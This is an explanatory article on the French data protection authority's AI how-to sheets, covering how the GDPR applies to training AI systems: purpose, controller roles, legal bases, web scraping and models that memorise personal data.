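# The CNIL's first AI how-to sheets: applying the GDPR to AI development, 2023–2024

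## From the 2023 action plan to the April 2024 text

The AI how-to sheets (in French, *fiches pratiques IA*) are guidance from the French data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), on how EU data protection law applies to building artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The CNIL put the first eight sheets out for public comment in October 2023, adopted the final text in January 2024 and published it on 8 April 2024. The sheets concern any organisation that uses data about people to design and train an AI system, whether a research laboratory or a company that sells chatbots.

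The CNIL is an independent administrative authority created by a French law of 6 January 1978, long before generative AI, as its *Rapport annuel 2024* notes. It issues guidance, gives opinions on government projects, investigates complaints and can take corrective measures against organisations that break the rules. Those rules are mainly in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

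Under the GDPR, *personal data* are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name in a forum comment or a number plate in the background of a photograph. *Processing* means anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting, storing and deleting them or training a model on them. The *data subject* is the person the data are about. The *controller* decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data, and is responsible for compliance. A *processor* processes data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Any processing needs at least one of six *legal bases*. In its plain-language summary of the sheets, *AI system development* (2026), the CNIL lists them as consent, a legal obligation, a contract, a task in the public interest, the protection of someone's vital interests, and legitimate interest, for which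 the controller must weigh its own lawful interest against the rights of the data subjects.

### From a new department to a draft

On 26 January 2023 the CNIL (2023) announced an AI department with a staff of five, including lawyers and engineers. The same day it opened a programme on "learning databases", the datasets on which developers train machine-learning systems. Many organisations had asked it whether certain ways of building and using such datasets were legal. The programme already excluded the use of finished systems, and it postponed questions about trained models, especially their distribution and re-use. Unlike the later sheets, it covered systems for police use as well as those under the GDPR.

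ChatGPT had been public for about two months at that point, and by spring generative AI was at the centre of the CNIL's plans. Its action plan of 16 May 2023, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), had four strands: understanding how AI systems work and affect people, guiding their development, supporting innovative companies, and auditing systems. The CNIL pursued guidance and enforcement together from the start. It had received several complaints against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and had opened an inspection procedure, while the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common positions, had set up a working group on ChatGPT. The plan listed six subjects for guidance, including the purpose of general-purpose systems, the selection of training data and how long developers may keep it. The first sheets covered five of the six, leaving the management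 of people's rights over their data for later.

On 27 July 2023 the CNIL published a call for contributions, *Travaux sur la constitution de bases de données pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Its questions included how a developer should define the purpose of training a model with no single planned use, and when people could reasonably expect freely accessible data about them to be used to train an AI system. The CNIL also invited respondents to identify public datasets that seemed to raise legal compliance problems.

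The CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2023) covers only nine replies, from five companies, a research institute, a health institution, a trade union and one individual. The consultation notice that followed gives the number as eight and omits the health institution. The CNIL's meetings with the main French companies, laboratories and public authorities in the field probably influenced the drafting more than these replies did.

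### The objection that the GDPR blocks AI

The CNIL published the draft on 11 October 2023, together with a statement, *Artificial intelligence*, on an objection it had heard repeatedly in those meetings. The objection was that four principles of the GDPR would hinder or even prevent AI research and its applications. Purpose limitation requires personal data to be used for a specific goal defined in advance. Data minimisation restricts the data to what that goal requires, and storage limitation restricts how long the controller may keep them. Limits on re-use stop a controller from freely using data collected for one purpose for another. These principles create difficulties for developers of large models, who cannot foresee every use, want as much data as possible, may need the dataset again for years and have often taken it from somebody else.

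The CNIL gave a short answer on each principle:

- **Purpose:** a developer need not define all future applications at the training stage, provided that it has properly defined the type of system and its main possible functions.
- **Minimisation:** training on very large datasets is permissible, but the developer must in principle have selected the data so as to optimise training and avoid unnecessary personal data.
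- **Storage:** long retention periods are possible for training datasets, which take heavy scientific and financial investment and sometimes become standards in their field.
- **Re-use:** a developer may train on existing datasets, including data publicly available on the internet, if the original collection was not manifestly unlawful and the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

All four answers allow the practice in principle. Three state their conditions outright, while the one on storage depends on whether the developer can justify how long it keeps the data. The CNIL thus answered the extreme objection, that the GDPR makes AI development impossible, but left the more practical complaint about cost and uncertainty to the sheets. Developers still have to find out what counts as "unnecessary" data or a "manifestly" unlawful collection. The CNIL also warned of "certain red lines"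 but did not name them in the statement.

### Consultation, adoption and translation

The CNIL extended the consultation deadline from 16 November to 15 December 2023, the date given in its consultation notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). In the same notice, it promised further sheets before the end of 2023 on legitimate interest, people's rights and the information they should receive, but these were delayed by about half a year.

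The CNIL adopted the final text on 18 January 2024, in its *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024* (2024), following a report by one of its commissioners, Claude Castelluccia. It published the text on 8 April 2024, a date it repeats in its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). An English translation followed on 7 June 2024. The English announcement, *AI* (2024), describes the CNIL as "today publishing" its first recommendations, which may be why Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNIL guidelines on development of AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives 7 June as the date of adoption. The translation is provided as a courtesy, and the French text prevails where the two differ.

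Counts of the sheets also vary, from eight to ten, though the contents barely differ. The draft had eight parts, an introduction and seven numbered sheets. In its notice, the CNIL counted nine documents because it included a template for describing a dataset, which was then an annex to sheet 7. The list in the deliberation has ten entries because the final text divides sheet 4 into two parts and the template is listed separately. When two CNIL staff members presented the final sheets to the public on 23 April 2024, their slides again gave the number as eight (Leautier and Artola, 2024, *Intelligence artificielle*).

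| Sheet | Subject |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Which systems, data and phases the sheets cover |
| 1 | Which legal regime applies |
| 2 | Defining a purpose |
| 3 | Who is controller, joint controller or processor |
| 4 (1/2) | Choosing a legal basis |
| 4 (2/2) | Tests and checks before re-using data |
| 5 | Carrying out an impact assessment |
| 6 | Data protection in the design of the system |
| 7 | Data protection in collecting and managing data |
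| Template | A form for describing a dataset |

### Who answered

The CNIL received 43 contributions, most of them from business. Its February 2024 summary, *Public consultation* (2024), lists 18 private companies, 10 organisations representing professionals and one consulting firm. It also lists eight non-profit organisations (three trade unions, two research institutes, a grouping of public research institutes, one think tank and one civil society association), four individuals and three public institutions. These figures add up to 44, but the CNIL's English announcement gives seven non-profit organisations, which makes the total 43.

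The summary groups comments by subject and attributes none of them to a named respondent. For example, some contributors found the draft's criteria for defining a purpose too loose and others found them too strict, but a reader cannot tell how many took each view or whether the only civil-society association was among them. The summary does show where the CNIL changed its text and where it declined to. On the scope of the sheets, the CNIL made some changes and declined others.

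### Development, deployment and fine-tuning

The sheets cover only what the CNIL calls the *development phase*. The introductory sheet, *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), divides this phase into steps. The developer first designs the system by choosing an architecture, the data needed and perhaps a pre-trained model to build on, and by running initial tests. It then collects, cleans and annotates the data, trains the model and measures its performance. If the intended product is a complete system, there is also an integration step, in which the developer connects the model to other software and gives it a user interface. The *deployment phase* begins when someone puts the system to use. Shutting a system down, or deleting the personal data in it, falls outside both phases. Data protection law still applies, but the sheets do not cover it.

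Some respondents questioned this split. The CNIL kept it, reasoning that the two phases happen at different times and may involve different organisations and affect different people. The last point is strong for a model trained on text from the web, because the people who wrote the text or are mentioned in it may never use the resulting product. Rules that covered only the product's users would leave them out.

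The CNIL conceded that the split fits less well where a company adapts someone else's model for an immediate use. It replied that some suppliers still build models from scratch, and that this step needs close attention because it involves the largest amounts of data. Respondents had also asked it to bring *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on new data, expressly into the scope of the sheets, and the CNIL agreed. The final text treats fine-tuning as a second development phase, distinct from the one that produced the original model. An organisation that fine-tunes a model has the same obligations as any other developer for the model it makes. The CNIL postponed the question of what the supplier of the original model must do when handing it on.

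Development is also hard to separate from deployment when a system keeps learning after its release, because it is trained further on its users' data. The CNIL counts this re-use as development, so the sheets still apply when a company trains its system continuously.

### Which systems and which data

The definition of AI changed between the draft and the final text, with little practical effect. The draft covered systems based on machine learning and systems based on logic and knowledge, according to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL opens public consultation*, written by lawyers at Covington. Respondents asked whether this matched the AI Act, the EU's separate regulation on AI, which was then close to adoption. The CNIL switched to the Act's definition, which starts from "a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and centres on the system's capacity to infer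 from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Directly below that definition, the introductory sheet still lists machine learning systems, logic-based systems and hybrids of the two as what it covers in practice.

Several contributors wanted a clearer distinction between a *model* and a *system*. The CNIL now treats the model as the product of training, and the system as the software built around that model, which an organisation can then deploy or fine-tune. It added that the distinction makes no real difference to GDPR compliance during development. That is plausible for data collection, because the same people's data are used either way. It is less obvious after training, when a model may have memorised some of those data and companies can transfer it without the rest of the system. The CNIL left most of these questions to later sheets.

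A developer also has to know whether its dataset contains personal data at all. The introductory sheet distinguishes three situations:

- If there are certainly no personal data, the sheets do not apply, though some of their advice may still be useful.
- If there certainly are, as with voice recordings or pictures of people, the sheets apply. A mixed dataset falls wholly under the GDPR when the developer cannot separate the personal data from the rest.
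- If there may be some, although the developer was not looking for them, the sheets apply too. Text is the usual example, since comments and prompts contain stray names and addresses.

In the third situation, the developer can search for the personal data and remove them, by hand during annotation or with software that detects faces or names. Once it has truly anonymised the data, the sheets no longer apply to what it does with them afterwards. But the CNIL acknowledged in its reply to comments that with very large volumes of unstructured text, audio or video, it is often very difficult to be certain that no personal data remain. It is therefore safest to assume that the GDPR applies to such datasets.

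The CNIL also notes in the same introductory sheet, under the heading *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, that the GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU even when the processing takes place elsewhere, and to organisations outside the EU that target people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. A French company that trains on a dataset assembled abroad, about people who live abroad, must therefore comply. So must a company in the EU that uses a model trained elsewhere, if the model contains personal data.

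### Sheet 1: which regime applies

French law has separate data protection regimes for police and criminal justice and for national defence and state security, and the GDPR covers nearly everything else. Sheet 1, the CNIL's *Determining the applicable legal regime* (2024), provides a test for deciding which regime governs a system's development, based on whether the developer already knows what the system is for.

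If the use is known from the beginning, and development serves exactly the same purpose as deployment, both phases generally fall under the same regime. The CNIL cites a decision of 22 July 2022 by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. However, development comes under the police regime only if three conditions are all met. First, the developer must have identified the operational use from the start, so that both phases share a single purpose. Second, that use must consist exclusively of preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime or carrying out sentences. Third, the controller during development must be a "competent authority", such as a police service. A private supplier would not normally meet the third condition.

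If a system's use is still undefined during development, as with a general-purpose system, development generally falls under the GDPR however the system is later used. The CNIL gives the example of a company that develops an image classifier to detect when someone crosses into an area. The company sells the classifier to a business that counts people entering a shopping mall, and the GDPR covers both development and deployment. It also sells the classifier to a national police service, which uses it to detect people crossing prohibited areas so that they can be prosecuted. The police regime then covers deployment by the police, but the GDPR still covers the company's development.

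Many respondents had misunderstood the draft of this sheet. They complained that it did not define "legal regime", state when the GDPR or the police rules applied, or distinguish between the different cases. The CNIL clarified the term and added examples for general-purpose systems, but did not change the test.

### Legal force, and the relation to the AI Act

Several contributors asked whether they had to follow the sheets. The January 2024 deliberation adopts them as a "recommendation", a form of what the CNIL calls soft law. In response to the comments, the CNIL added an explanation to the introduction and distinguished three kinds of statement more clearly throughout the sheets. Some statements restate existing legal obligations, typically with the word "must". Others recommend a way of meeting those obligations, and a controller may choose a different way, under its own responsibility,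 if it can justify the choice. The third kind, good practices, goes beyond what the law requires.

A company that trains on personal data without a legal basis breaks the GDPR, regardless of what the CNIL has written about AI, while one that never consults an ethics committee only passes over a good practice. The recommendations are not binding, but they still carry weight, because a controller that departs from one needs a reason ready in case the CNIL asks, whereas a controller that follows it can point to the regulator's own text. The CNIL's wording is sometimes inconsistent with this non-binding status. In the English version of the introduction, the CNIL writes that applying the sheets is "no longer mandatory" after anonymisation, which implies that it was mandatory before.

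The AI Act was the other main source of uncertainty. Many contributors asked how its definitions, roles and documentation duties fitted with those of the GDPR. The Act sorts systems by risk, from prohibited through high-risk to minimal, and places most of its duties on their providers. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data and places its duties on controllers and processors, so one company can have obligations under both for the same project. In the introductory sheet, the CNIL said that the Act complements data protection law and does not replace it, and that the sheets applied at once, regardless of when the Act took effect. One passage of the introduction calls the Act "just adopted", while another still calls it a proposal.

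The CNIL clarified some of the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act, notably on roles and on when a high-risk system needs an impact assessment. It left more precise rules to joint work in the EDPB. In June 2025 the CNIL reported that European guidelines on how the two laws fit together were still in preparation. In its January 2026 summary, it keeps to the rule that both laws apply wherever a developer uses personal data to build an AI system.

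A second consultation, on seven more sheets, drew 62 contributions between June and October 2024. On 22 July 2025, the CNIL completed the series on development with recommendations on annotation, security and the status of trained models, which it announced in *AI* (2025). The updated summary of 5 January 2026 arranges the earlier and later sheets as a sequence of steps, including new ones on legitimate interest and web scraping.

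## Stating a purpose and deciding who is responsible

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot and plans to train the language model behind it on text from the public web. The text includes news articles, blogs and forum posts, so it contains names, opinions and stories about identifiable people. Before collecting any of it, the company must state what the training is for (sheet 2). It must also work out whether it is the controller (sheet 3).

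In sheet 2, *Defining a purpose* (2024), the CNIL requires a training dataset containing personal data to have a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose. The developer must set the purpose when the project starts, state it in terms people can understand, and keep it compatible with the organisation's own tasks. Data minimisation, storage limitation and the duty to inform data subjects all depend on the stated purpose, so a vague one weakens all three. For example, if a company's aim is simply "better AI", it is hard to say which data are unnecessary or when they have been kept too long.

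### A use known from the start

When a developer builds a system for one defined use, the purpose of development follows from the purpose of deployment. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that photographs trains in service, with passengers on board, to train an algorithm that measures how crowded they are. If measuring crowding is a proper purpose for the finished system, training the algorithm has a proper purpose too. A system with several defined uses can have several purposes.

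The two phases still count as separate processing, and the organisation must check the legal basis, the information it gives people, the amount of data and the retention period for each. The chatbot company could rely on this simpler rule if it were building, say, an assistant that only answers questions about train tickets. But it wants a model that customers can use for many tasks, so it has to meet the requirements for general-purpose systems.

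### General-purpose systems

For a general-purpose system, whose future applications the developer need not list, the stated purpose must contain two elements. One is the type of system, in terms clear enough for data subjects. The other is its "technically feasible functionalities and capabilities", meaning those that the controller can reasonably foresee during development. The CNIL illustrates the test with wordings that pass and wordings that fail:

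| Stated purpose | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model that can answer questions, generate text and code, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, analyse feelings, "etc." | Passes | Gives type and capabilities |
| A voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age, gender, "etc." | Passes | Gives type and capabilities |
| A computer vision model that can detect vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture, road signs, "etc." | Passes | Gives type and capabilities |
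| A generative AI model | Fails | Gives no capabilities |
| Development and improvement of an AI system | Fails | Gives neither |
| A model to identify a person's age | Fails | Gives no type |

The description of the age-estimation model fails because people can't tell from it whether the developer will use their faces, their voices or something they wrote. The test is how much the description tells them, so a model that writes text on any subject can pass even though it does far more than estimate age.

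The CNIL adds three good practices. The developer can name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk in use, such as those that would make a system "high risk" under the AI Act. It can also name functions that the design excludes, for example because a language model handles only short texts or a vision system is too slow for real-time detection. Developers often learn such limits only from testing, so the CNIL allows them to add these details at the end of development. The developer can also describe the conditions of use, including known use cases and whether it will sell the model, offer it as an online service or publish it as open source.

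The developer should also remind whoever deploys the system to define their own precise purpose. The CNIL recommends that the developer consider the risks of known or reasonably possible deployments during development, even if another organisation will be the controller once the system is deployed.

### Whether a list of capabilities limits anything

The respondents who found these criteria too loose feared they would undermine data minimisation and purpose limitation. Those who found them too strict objected that nobody can predict the uses of an AI system while building it. The CNIL kept both criteria, replying that they allow for unknown applications while preserving the principle of a defined purpose. In its January 2026 summary, the CNIL answers a similar objection, that models may develop characteristics nobody anticipated, by saying that the requirement must adapt to AI "without, however,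 disappearing".

The complaint about strictness is the weaker of the two, because a developer has to list only the capabilities it can reasonably foresee, rather than the model's uses. If the chatbot company's model turns out to be able to play chess, the company has not broken any rule by leaving chess off the list.

The complaint about looseness is harder to answer. The accepted wording for a language model includes answering questions and generating text according to context, which covers almost everything such a model does, and "etc." can cover the rest. This does little to help decide which data are unnecessary. The developer of the street-scene model in the table has no evident reason to collect photographs of living rooms, because living rooms contain none of the listed objects. The chatbot company, however, can argue that almost any text, including a forum thread about somebody's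 divorce, helps a model answer questions.

People can still learn from the list that their posts may go into a language model. The list also prevents the company from using the same posts for an unrelated project, such as a database of profiles of forum members, without first checking that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. And an inspector can compare the list with what the company did. If the company had deliberately trained the model to identify anonymous authors by their writing style, it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen that capability.

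These effects mostly concern unrelated or concealed aims. In ordinary development of a broad model, the list of excluded functions would probably restrict the company more, but it is optional. A careful statement by the chatbot company would follow the accepted wording and add some specifics. For instance, it could say that customers might use the model to screen job applicants, that the design excludes searches for information about private individuals, and that the company will offer the model only as an online service.

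### Scientific research

Researchers often cannot fully define their aim at the start, so the CNIL lets them state a less precise purpose for scientific research and clarify it as the project progresses. Research also has exceptions to some other duties, such as those on people's rights and retention periods, which gives companies a reason to describe their work as research.

In some cases, the nature of the organisation or its funding is enough to presume a research purpose. Examples are a university, a public research centre or a grant from the French National Research Agency. For private research without public funding, the CNIL uses five criteria based on the Frascati Manual, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines research and development:

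- **Novelty:** the work aims at new results. An article in a peer-reviewed journal or a patent can show this.
- **Creativity:** the work rests on original and non-obvious ideas and contributes to scientific knowledge. A strong sign is that the knowledge benefits people outside the organisation.
- **Uncertainty:** the final outcome is not known in advance.
- **Systematicity:** the work has a plan and a budget and follows a scientific method.
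- **Transferability or reproducibility:** others can replicate the results or apply them more widely. Publishing the study and its method is a strong sign.

The controller must in principle show that it meets all five criteria. If it can't, the project needs a case-by-case analysis. The chatbot company could probably show a plan, a budget and an uncertain outcome, but it will struggle to show creativity and transferability if it keeps its methods and results secret. A side project could qualify more easily. In the CNIL's example, developers build a proof of concept for machine learning that needs less training data and document it scientifically for publication.

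### Controller, joint controllers or processor

In sheet 3, *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* (2024), the CNIL uses the term "essential means" for the decisions about how data is processed that matter most in identifying the controller. These include the type of data, the people concerned, the recipients and the duration. In an example that matches the chatbot company almost exactly, the provider of a conversational agent trains its language model on publicly available internet data. The provider is the controller for that re-use because it chose the purpose and selected the data.

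The company is still the controller even though other people put the text online. In principle, those who publish data and those who re-use them are each responsible for their own processing. The CNIL applies the same reasoning to a video streaming platform that trains a recommendation system on its customers' data. The platform already held the data to provide its service, but it is also the controller for the new processing.

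Organisations can be joint controllers when they make decisions together. The CNIL gives the example of academic hospitals that train a system to analyse medical images through federated learning, a technique in which each participant trains on its own data and shares model updates instead of the data. Each hospital starts as a separate controller of its patients' data, but the hospitals are jointly responsible for the training because they choose the aim, the data and the learning protocol together.

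In another of the CNIL's examples, a town works with a software company and a supplier of video equipment to analyse the behaviour of vehicles on a road. The town uses the software in real time, and the contract allows the companies to use the footage to improve it. All three are joint controllers of the training dataset if they decide together on its purpose and essential means. If one company re-uses the footage for research that benefits only that company, it may become a separate controller for that use. Joint controllers must agree openly on who does what, but a data subject can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says.

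If the chatbot company hires a contractor to collect web text and specifies the sources, the categories of data and the quality requirements, the contractor is likely to be a processor. The company must then sign a data processing agreement and make sure the contractor complies with the GDPR. A supplier that builds a dataset on its own initiative and uses it to develop systems for various customers is likely to be a controller for that dataset. The CNIL calls the use of one dataset for several customers "generally a decisive indication" that the supplier is a controller, at least for building the dataset. The supplier may still be a processor for the work it does on each customer's own data.

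Some respondents found these criteria and examples too prescriptive. The CNIL replied that it was only explaining the criteria in the EDPB's general guidelines on controllers and processors, not creating new ones. A "provider" under the AI Act can be a controller, a joint controller or a processor under the GDPR, depending on the facts. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the general guidance on roles that the CNIL adopted on 6 June 2025 gives more weight to actual decisions than to contractual labels.

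In its January 2026 summary, the CNIL gives a clearer rule for suppliers who work to order. The customer is the controller if it determines both the purpose and the techniques, but the supplier is the controller if it receives only a goal and designs the system itself. In sheet 3, the CNIL had said only that such a supplier "may be a processor", depending on the case.

The new line gives an answer in a common situation, such as a bank that orders a fraud detection system and leaves the rest to the supplier. The reasoning is less clear, because the bank chose the purpose, which is one of the two decisions that define a controller. Joint control might describe the arrangement better. The EDPB's guidelines also let a processor choose hardware, software and detailed security measures, so making technical choices should not by itself make a supplier a controller. The line is easiest to justify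 where the supplier also decides whose data to use.

### Models that have memorised personal data

A model can memorise parts of its training texts and, given a suitable prompt, reproduce a name, an address or a whole passage. After the consultation, the CNIL added an example to sheet 3 about a provider that fine-tunes such a model. The provider is a controller if it pursues its own purpose and determines the essential means, including the new dataset. In its reply to the comments, the CNIL also said that distributing, storing or maintaining a model that has memorised personal data is itself processing of personal data.

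Under that rule, the chatbot company has duties to the people in its dataset for as long as it keeps or distributes the model, even after it deletes the text, unless the model is anonymous.

In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that data protection authorities should assess each claim of anonymity separately. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it or obtain such data through queries. The CNIL has since paraphrased the opinion more strongly, writing in July 2025 that the GDPR "often applies" to models trained on personal data and in January 2026 that they fall under it "in most cases". The EDPB did not estimate how many models would fail the test.

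The CNIL had been gathering views on the same subject since June 2024, through the CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025), and it published its sheet on the status of models in July 2025. As the CNIL explains in the January 2026 summary, the developer has to assess whether anyone could extract personal data from the model by means reasonably likely to be used. Signs that it should test this with actual attacks include:

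- rare, precise or duplicated items in the training data;
- a model with many parameters relative to the amount of data;
- a model whose function is to generate content similar to its training data;
- successful attacks on similar models.

The chatbot company should expect to run such attacks, because its model generates text and was trained on web pages, which often repeat one another.

A model that fails can still form part of a system whose use falls outside the GDPR, if the system reliably prevents extraction. Possible measures include restricting access, filtering outputs and making it impossible to retrieve the model. According to the CNIL's checklist (2025), the developer must attack the whole system to verify that it prevents extraction, and reassess the result regularly. The chatbot company might succeed if it offers the model only through its own website, but it would give up most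 of these protections by publishing the model for download. To make testing easier, the CNIL and three partners, including the French cybersecurity agency, are developing a software library in a project called PANAME.

If the model is not anonymous, people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the dataset. When someone makes a valid erasure request, the CNIL expects the developer to retrain the model by default, if it still has the training data. The developer can group requests and take up to three months. If the developer can show that retraining would be disproportionate, it may use filters instead, as long as they are effective and robust. Filters are more likely for large language models because retraining them is expensive.

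### Responsibilities along the value chain

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds on another's model. Suppose the chatbot company publishes its model and an insurer fine-tunes it. Each company is a controller for its own training. If the insurer's version reveals a stranger's address from the web text used to train the original model, the examples in sheet 3 do not make clear which company must deal with the complaint.

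When respondents to a later consultation asked about the roles of developers and deployers, the CNIL (2025) referred them back to sheet 3. On 22 July 2025, however, it promised recommendations for the second half of that year, with a public consultation, on the responsibilities of model designers, re-users and integrators. The recommendations were to cover open source and models that are not anonymous.

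The CNIL appears to have missed that date. Its January 2026 summary still refers developers to sheet 3 for questions about roles. Its programme for 2026 again includes clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. AI agents also pass data between many services, and the CNIL (2026) observes in a July 2026 note that these sometimes opaque flows make it harder to attribute responsibility.

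The January 2026 summary gives part of the answer. A developer that retrains its model after a request must send the new version to the model's users, and its contracts must require them to use only regularly updated versions. The CNIL also suggests download tracking and licence terms that pass people's requests down the chain. These measures suit a company with known customers, but they are much harder to apply to an open model that strangers have already copied, modified and republished. On 26 August 2026 the CNIL released an updated version of Genmod, a demonstration tool for exploring how open models descend from one another. It could help people locate models that may have inherited memorised data, but not decide who must remove them.

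## Legal bases, sensitive data and the re-use of existing datasets

Once the chatbot company has stated its purpose and established that it is the controller, it needs a legal basis for collecting web text and training on it. The first half of the CNIL's sheet 4, *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), covers legal bases and *sensitive data*, meaning the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as health or political opinions. Nobody may process sensitive data unless an exception applies. The second half covers re-used data.

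### Consent, contract, public task and legal obligation

The sheet discusses five of the six legal bases, leaving out the protection of vital interests. Four of the five are of little use to the company.

Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. It suits a developer who films volunteers to train a system that recognises gestures. An employer can rarely rely on it, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The CNIL considers valid consent often impossible for data taken from the web, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned and has trouble identifying them. For the same reason, the developer could not reliably act on a withdrawal of consent.

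A contract can serve as the legal basis only if the data subject is a party to it and the processing is objectively necessary to perform it. The CNIL accepts this basis, subject to the details, for a text editor whose subscribers pay for personalised email drafting, because the editor needs their data to personalise the drafts. It rejects it for a social network that announces in its terms of use that it will re-use members' data to develop and improve products, because the network can provide its service without that re-use. The CNIL relies on the EU Court of Justice's July 2023 ruling in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority. The chatbot company cannot use this basis for most of the people in its dataset, because it has no contract with them.

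The public-interest basis requires a legal text that gives the controller its task. A public laboratory that studies the French language can use this basis to train a model on social media comments that it soon anonymises. Private laboratories can also use it if a legal text gives them a public-interest task, but a company that simply sells a chatbot has no such task.

Several respondents to the 2023 consultation wanted to use legal obligation as the basis for developing AI systems, for example to detect money laundering or moderate content. In response, the CNIL added a passage on the limits of this basis. The law must at least define the purpose of the processing, and few laws are specific enough to require anyone to develop an AI system. Insurers, for instance, use statistical models to assess risk, but their general solvency duties are too imprecise to make developing such models a legal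 necessity. The CNIL noted that a company may still rely on a legal obligation when it uses a finished system.

### Legitimate interest

That leaves legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on data subjects must not be disproportionate, given what they can reasonably expect. Sheet 4 illustrates the third condition with two examples. The CNIL accepts that legitimate interest may cover an organisation that collects public comments from forums, blogs and websites to train a system that predicts how much the general public will like works of art. In the other example, a company wants to predict a person's psychological profile from online data. Its commercial interest is "likely to be insufficient", and it must find another legal basis or abandon the project. Both projects use online data, but the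 art system estimates public taste, whereas the profiling system draws intimate conclusions about individuals.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) uses the same three-step test and gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example of a legitimate interest. The example settles only the first step for the chatbot company, which must still show that no less intrusive method would work and that its interest outweighs the effect on the people in the dataset.

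On 19 June 2025 the CNIL published two more sheets, one on legitimate interest and one on web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. The first, published in English as *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), confirms that a commercial interest can be legitimate, citing a 2024 ruling of the EU Court (*Tennisbond*, C-621/22). But it gives less weight to an interest that benefits only one company than to one that society shares, and less to a vague interest, such as "providing new services to its users", than to a precise one. The chatbot company therefore has a reason to describe its aims in more detail than sheet 2 requires.

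Civil-society groups objected to making legitimate interest the default and wanted the CNIL to require consent. They argued that data from consenting users would be enough to train models. The CNIL correctly replied that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, but this does not answer the groups' factual claim. If such data were enough, scraping would fail the necessity condition. The chatbot company should be ready to explain why data from consenting users, or text without personal data, would not produce a comparable model.

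Many respondents also argued that people could not have expected anyone to train AI on their posts, at least before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The CNIL declined to give a general answer. It asks controllers to consider whether the data are public, the kind of site they come from, the site's restrictions, the type of publication and the person's connection to the controller. The list omits the date of the post, although it seems relevant. Someone who described a divorce on a forum in 2009 might have expected strangers and search engines to find the post, but would hardly have expected anyone to train a language model on it.

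### Rules for web scraping

The GDPR does not prohibit scraping as such, the CNIL confirms in its second June 2025 sheet, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026). In sheet 7 it had already set three limits: developers should collect only freely accessible data, set precise criteria in advance and delete irrelevant data. The 2025 sheet expands these into a list of mandatory measures, which Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* summarises. A developer must:

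- define its collection criteria before it starts;
- filter out categories it does not need, such as bank details or location data;
- where filtering is not feasible, exclude whole types of site, such as those used mainly by minors;
- delete irrelevant data as soon as it identifies them;
- exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping, through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA.

Some respondents doubted that effective filters existed and asked what could count as irrelevant to a general-purpose model. Developers can address the first problem by excluding whole sites. The second remains because such a broad purpose does little to limit the data. For the chatbot company, the relevance rule mainly excludes data such as account numbers and lists of addresses.

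The last measure, respecting robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs, is new. A robots.txt file lists the pages that a site's operator doesn't want crawlers to visit, and a CAPTCHA is a test meant to block automated visitors. The CNIL made it mandatory to respect both because they are widespread and express a clear refusal. It also considers that scraping a site that uses either one can never fall within people's reasonable expectations. If a site refuses scraping only in its terms of use, the CNIL only recommends that developers comply, unless the terms bind them by contract. One respondent had argued that it was impractical for developers to exclude sites that refuse in this way.

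In its June 2026 dossier *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory says that these signals offer limited guarantees and that CAPTCHAs are far from infallible. The signals also express the site operator's choice. A forum member who objects to scraping cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file, and if the owner welcomes crawlers, everyone's posts are open to them.

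Individuals depend more on the additional safeguards. These include excluding health forums, pornographic sites and genealogy databases by default, pseudonymising data immediately after collection, and letting people object in advance without giving a reason. They now also include limiting collection to freely accessible data, which the CNIL defines as content that anyone can read without an account. None of these safeguards is compulsory, but a developer may need some of them to pass the balancing test. Many respondents called advance opt-out lists unworkable, because developers often cannot tell whose data they hold. The CNIL still encourages technical solutions, but it suspended its plan for a voluntary register of organisations that scrape for AI after many likely participants opposed it.

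The EDPB is preparing common European rules. It adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the draft treats consent as generally unworkable for scraping at scale and legitimate interest as the main legal basis. It also calls for detailed public notices and a way to opt out before collection. If the final version keeps that opt-out as a requirement, it will go further than the CNIL, which treats it as an additional safeguard.

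### Sensitive data collected by accident

A large collection of web text will almost certainly include remarks about people's illnesses, religion or sex lives. One exception in Article 9 covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". After the *Meta* ruling, it applies only if that person made a deliberate and informed choice to address the general public. The exception might cover a politician's blog, but not a post in which someone mentions a neighbour's depression.

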